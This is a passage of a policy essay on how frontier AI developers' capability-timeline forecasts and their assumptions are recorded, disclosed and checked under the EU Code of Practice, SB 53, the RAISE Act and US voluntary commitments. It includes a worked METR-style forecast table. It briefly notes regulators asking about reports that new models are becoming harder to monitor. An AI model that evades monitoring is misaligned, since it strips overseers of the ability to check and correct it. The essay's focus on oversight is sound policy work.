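Under Commitment 10, signatories must keep descriptions of a model's architecture, tests, safeguards and integration into larger systems for at least ten years after its release. The list doesn't include timeline estimates. Signatories must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management so that they can show them to the regulator on request, but they needn't keep this information in one place. An old forecast might or might not survive as part of the record of a decision.

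A broader argument is that signatories should check their forecasts anyway, because they have promised a "state-of-the-art" framework. The glossary defines that term as going beyond best practice, and the chapter's principles favour reading its terms in light of their purpose. If one leading company began to publish scored forecasts, the regulator could argue that the state of the art had moved and that other companies should follow. That reading seems reasonable, but a company's lawyers would have many arguments against it, so a sentence explicitly requiring the checks would be better.

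The regulator could add a requirement to record failed assumptions when it next reviews the Code. It does so at least every two years, so a review is due by about the middle of 2027, and it can issue guidance in the meantime. One sentence would be enough: "When a model reaches a tier, or the company changes an estimate, the changelog will give the previous estimate and identify any assumption that failed."

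### What the regulator receives and what the public sees

Companies send the full, unredacted framework and every update to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, within five business days of approving each. They normally send the Model Report by the day of release. A company acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version without delay that includes the conditions under which its justification would fail.

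The AI Office can therefore file each version and, when a model crosses a tier, check the old estimate against what happened, which companies don't have to do. Two events from 2026 would be good cases to start with.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had critical cyberattack abilities. If OpenAI's framework followed the Code, the AI Office should already have had an estimate of when an OpenAI model would reach that level. The July version of that estimate would show whether OpenAI's staff had expected this to happen by 1 September.

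Anthropic declared in November that it had met its automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The Code's definition of loss of control covers AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI, so the threshold would fit as a tier for that risk. If Anthropic treats it as one, it should have updated its estimate when its expectations changed and sent the new version to the AI Office within days of its approval.

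The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a Model Report must describe the results and safeguards in broad terms. The measure sets no minimum content for a framework summary, so a company can leave out its timeline estimates. CSET criticises these rules for greatly reducing public scrutiny.

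A company that publishes no dates, or only a loose one like the "early 2027" in Anthropic's roadmap, may still have given the AI Office a detailed probability distribution over dates. The lack of a detailed public forecast is therefore weak evidence that the company has not made one.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that companies decide what "safe" means, which test result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. This is slightly overstated for signatories, since the AI Office can ask for their key decisions and their reasons for relying on particular methods, but it has to know what to ask for. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices, which would make companies' choices visible without dictating them. Timeline assumptions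 would fit well in it.

### METR's sample forecast section

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework written for the Code could look like. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer, and warns that it may not fully meet the Code and isn't necessarily METR's ideal. Its timelines section has blanks for the probability of exceeding the current tier within a given number of months, three percentiles, a justification, the underlying assumptions and the sources of uncertainty. The developer fills in this section once for each risk.

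METR's example of a cyber tier is a model that succeeds half the time on attack tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Suppose the invented company passed that tier some time ago. In January 2027 its best model manages 16-hour tasks, and its next tier is at 128 hours, which is three doublings away. Its staff might complete the form like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timeline estimate | 50 per cent probability of exceeding our current tier within 15 months |
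| 10th percentile | 9 months (October 2027) |
| 50th percentile | 15 months (April 2028) |
| 90th percentile | 27 months (April 2029) |
| Justification | Three doublings, at 3, 5 or 9 months each |
| Underlying assumptions | Training compute grows as planned; our testers bring out most of what the model can do |
| Uncertainty factors | Few of our tasks take longer than 100 hours; AI may speed up our own research |

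This is much more useful than "between October 2027 and April 2029", though both describe the same range. If the safeguards take 15 months, a manager can see that a company starting today has an even chance of being late. A reviewer can also check the percentiles over time. Out of twenty such forecasts, about two crossings should come before the 10th percentile and about sixteen between the 10th and the 90th. If eight came before the 10th, the staff's predicted dates would be much too late.

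Both assumptions need a signpost, and "as planned" should refer to a specific plan. METR's sample does link assumptions to action elsewhere, by having the developer promise a full risk assessment whenever there are material changes to its risk determination "or its underlying assumptions". A company that copied this sentence would need a way to notice such changes, which would give it a reason to add signposts and owners.

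In METR's biology tier, the sample developer presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does as well on written biology tests as three 2025 models whose makers had taken precautions. The presumption holds unless later evidence, "such as results from a biological uplift wet lab study", suggests otherwise. Active Site's trial with novices was too small to overturn the presumption on its own, but a company using METR's wording would have had to consider it.

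### The plan to pool forecasts

Under Measure 1.1, a company's estimates may take into account aggregate forecasts produced with other companies. In March 2026, signatories met to consider how this might work. Companies would answer forecasting questions once or twice a year, and the answers would be anonymised and combined.

The plan has advantages. It would average independent estimates, and a company may answer more frankly if nobody can trace the answer back to it. It would also give smaller signatories with no forecasting staff a decent starting point.

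However, pooling the numbers without the assumptions would leave readers unable to tell how far to revise the forecast when new evidence arrives. Suppose six companies estimate the chance that some model will cross a shared cyber threshold within a year. Three say 10 per cent because they assume that task length doubles every seven months, and three say 70 per cent because they assume four months. The average is 40 per cent, which none of the companies estimated. If new tests support the four-month rate, a reader who knows the assumptions can set aside the low estimates and revise the forecast to about 70 per cent.

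Agreement could also be weaker evidence than it looks. If all six companies say 10 per cent, they may all be assuming that their testers bring out most of what a model can do, and if that assumption fails, they will all be wrong. Asking each company for its two most important assumptions, with a probability for each, would expose this with little extra work.

The questions also need a common threshold. Each company sets its own tiers, so "When will you reach your next tier?" would mean something different to each. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk tests are also hard to compare across companies, because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. A question whose answers are to be pooled would have to name one test, one score and the person who runs the test.

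Anonymity also prevents anyone from learning which company forecasts well. The AI Office could keep the names confidential and send each company its own score. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual surveys and almost threefold between half-yearly ones, so surveying twice a year is better.

The AI Office doesn't appear to have announced a decision on the plan. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the signatories met again on 17 July and discussed post-market monitoring, copyright and "marginal-risk" clauses, but it doesn't mention pooled forecasts. Marginal-risk clauses let a company accept more risk because its competitors are releasing potentially unsafe models, and the AI Office stressed that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances. A company that invokes one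 relies on a view of what its competitors have or will soon have, so a pooled forecast with its assumptions would help the AI Office judge whether that view was reasonable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these rules in their first year, but gained that power on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand documents, test models itself, require a company to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving inaccurate information in response to a request. The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

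These powers are enough to check forecasts. The AI Office could ask a company for the internal estimates behind its framework's forecast and see whether they match. It has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee could use it to report that staff expected a model to cross a capability threshold in six months when the framework's forecast was three years.

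So far the AI Office has had more urgent concerns. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. "Safety" could include timeline estimates, though the requests followed a series of cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

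Regulators are right to deal with actual incidents before old forecasts, but an incident is also a good time to review those forecasts, because it may show that an assumption has failed. Three civil-society groups told EU leaders in an open letter, also described by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. Comparing an old estimate with a known outcome is among the easiest checks, since the AI Office should already have both.

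### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and decide when to update the framework. They must review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. The law has no equivalent of Measure 1.1, and its list of required topics includes neither the date when a developer expects to cross a threshold nor the assumptions behind that date.

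SB 53 requires more publication than the EU Code because companies must publish the framework itself, though they may redact it to protect trade secrets and security. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use. A company could include a forecast in the framework or in these summaries, and California could encourage this with little change to the law.

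SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption might make forecasts safer to publish. If a forecast turned out badly, the company could use a dated list of assumptions and evidence to show that the forecast was reasonable when it was made. The same list could be used against a company that had ignored its own warning signs.

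New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. It mainly requires developers to publish information about their safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These requirements cover current practice and past events, so a developer could meet both without recording when it expected a model to become dangerous.

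At the federal level, companies have made voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, which centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

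Meta's signature matters here because Meta has not signed the EU Code. Whether the audits cover forecasts will depend on what the companies ask the auditors to examine. An auditor who checks only that a control exists will pass a company that tests every model on time, even if the company has badly misjudged when the next one will be dangerous. Asking auditors to also compare last year's expectations with this year's models would close that gap.

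The government has a separate voluntary framework for seeing leading models before release, which a presidential order called for in June 2026. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether companies submit forecasts or assumptions. The order provided for access up to 30 days before release. Testing a nearly finished model in that time can produce a capability determination, but too late to help a company whose safeguards take 15 months.

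### Forecasts by official bodies

Regulators need their own forecasts to decide how many staff to hire and which rules to update. When the Code came out, the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter warned that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, where staff always faced urgent deadlines. They recommended a foresight unit with a strong technical record.

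The AI Office has since done some of this work. According to Uuk, it presented a review of technological developments at an advisory body's meeting on 16 November 2026, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Such a review describes the current situation, so the AI Office would have to add what it expects to happen, by when and with what probability, for the review to be checked against later events.

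Governments also rely on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which independent experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supplied part of its secretariat. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the report's scenarios and forecasts draw on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The Forecasting Research Institute has publicly scored some of its earlier forecasts, including embarrassing ones, which is a good reason for officials to use its work. But those scores measure how well its own participants forecast, not whether officials drew sensible conclusions from the forecasts.

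The UK institute has no regulations to enforce, and no law requires it to assess its past forecasts every year, as one does for the Office for Budget Responsibility. It is therefore largely free to choose whether to record its expectations and revisit them. It is well placed to do so because it tests models from several companies and has no product to sell. Before each round of tests, it could record the scores it expects from the next models, then publish how they compare with the results. Companies could then compare their own forecasts with the institute's, and a regulator that asked companies for a track record could show them the institute's in return.
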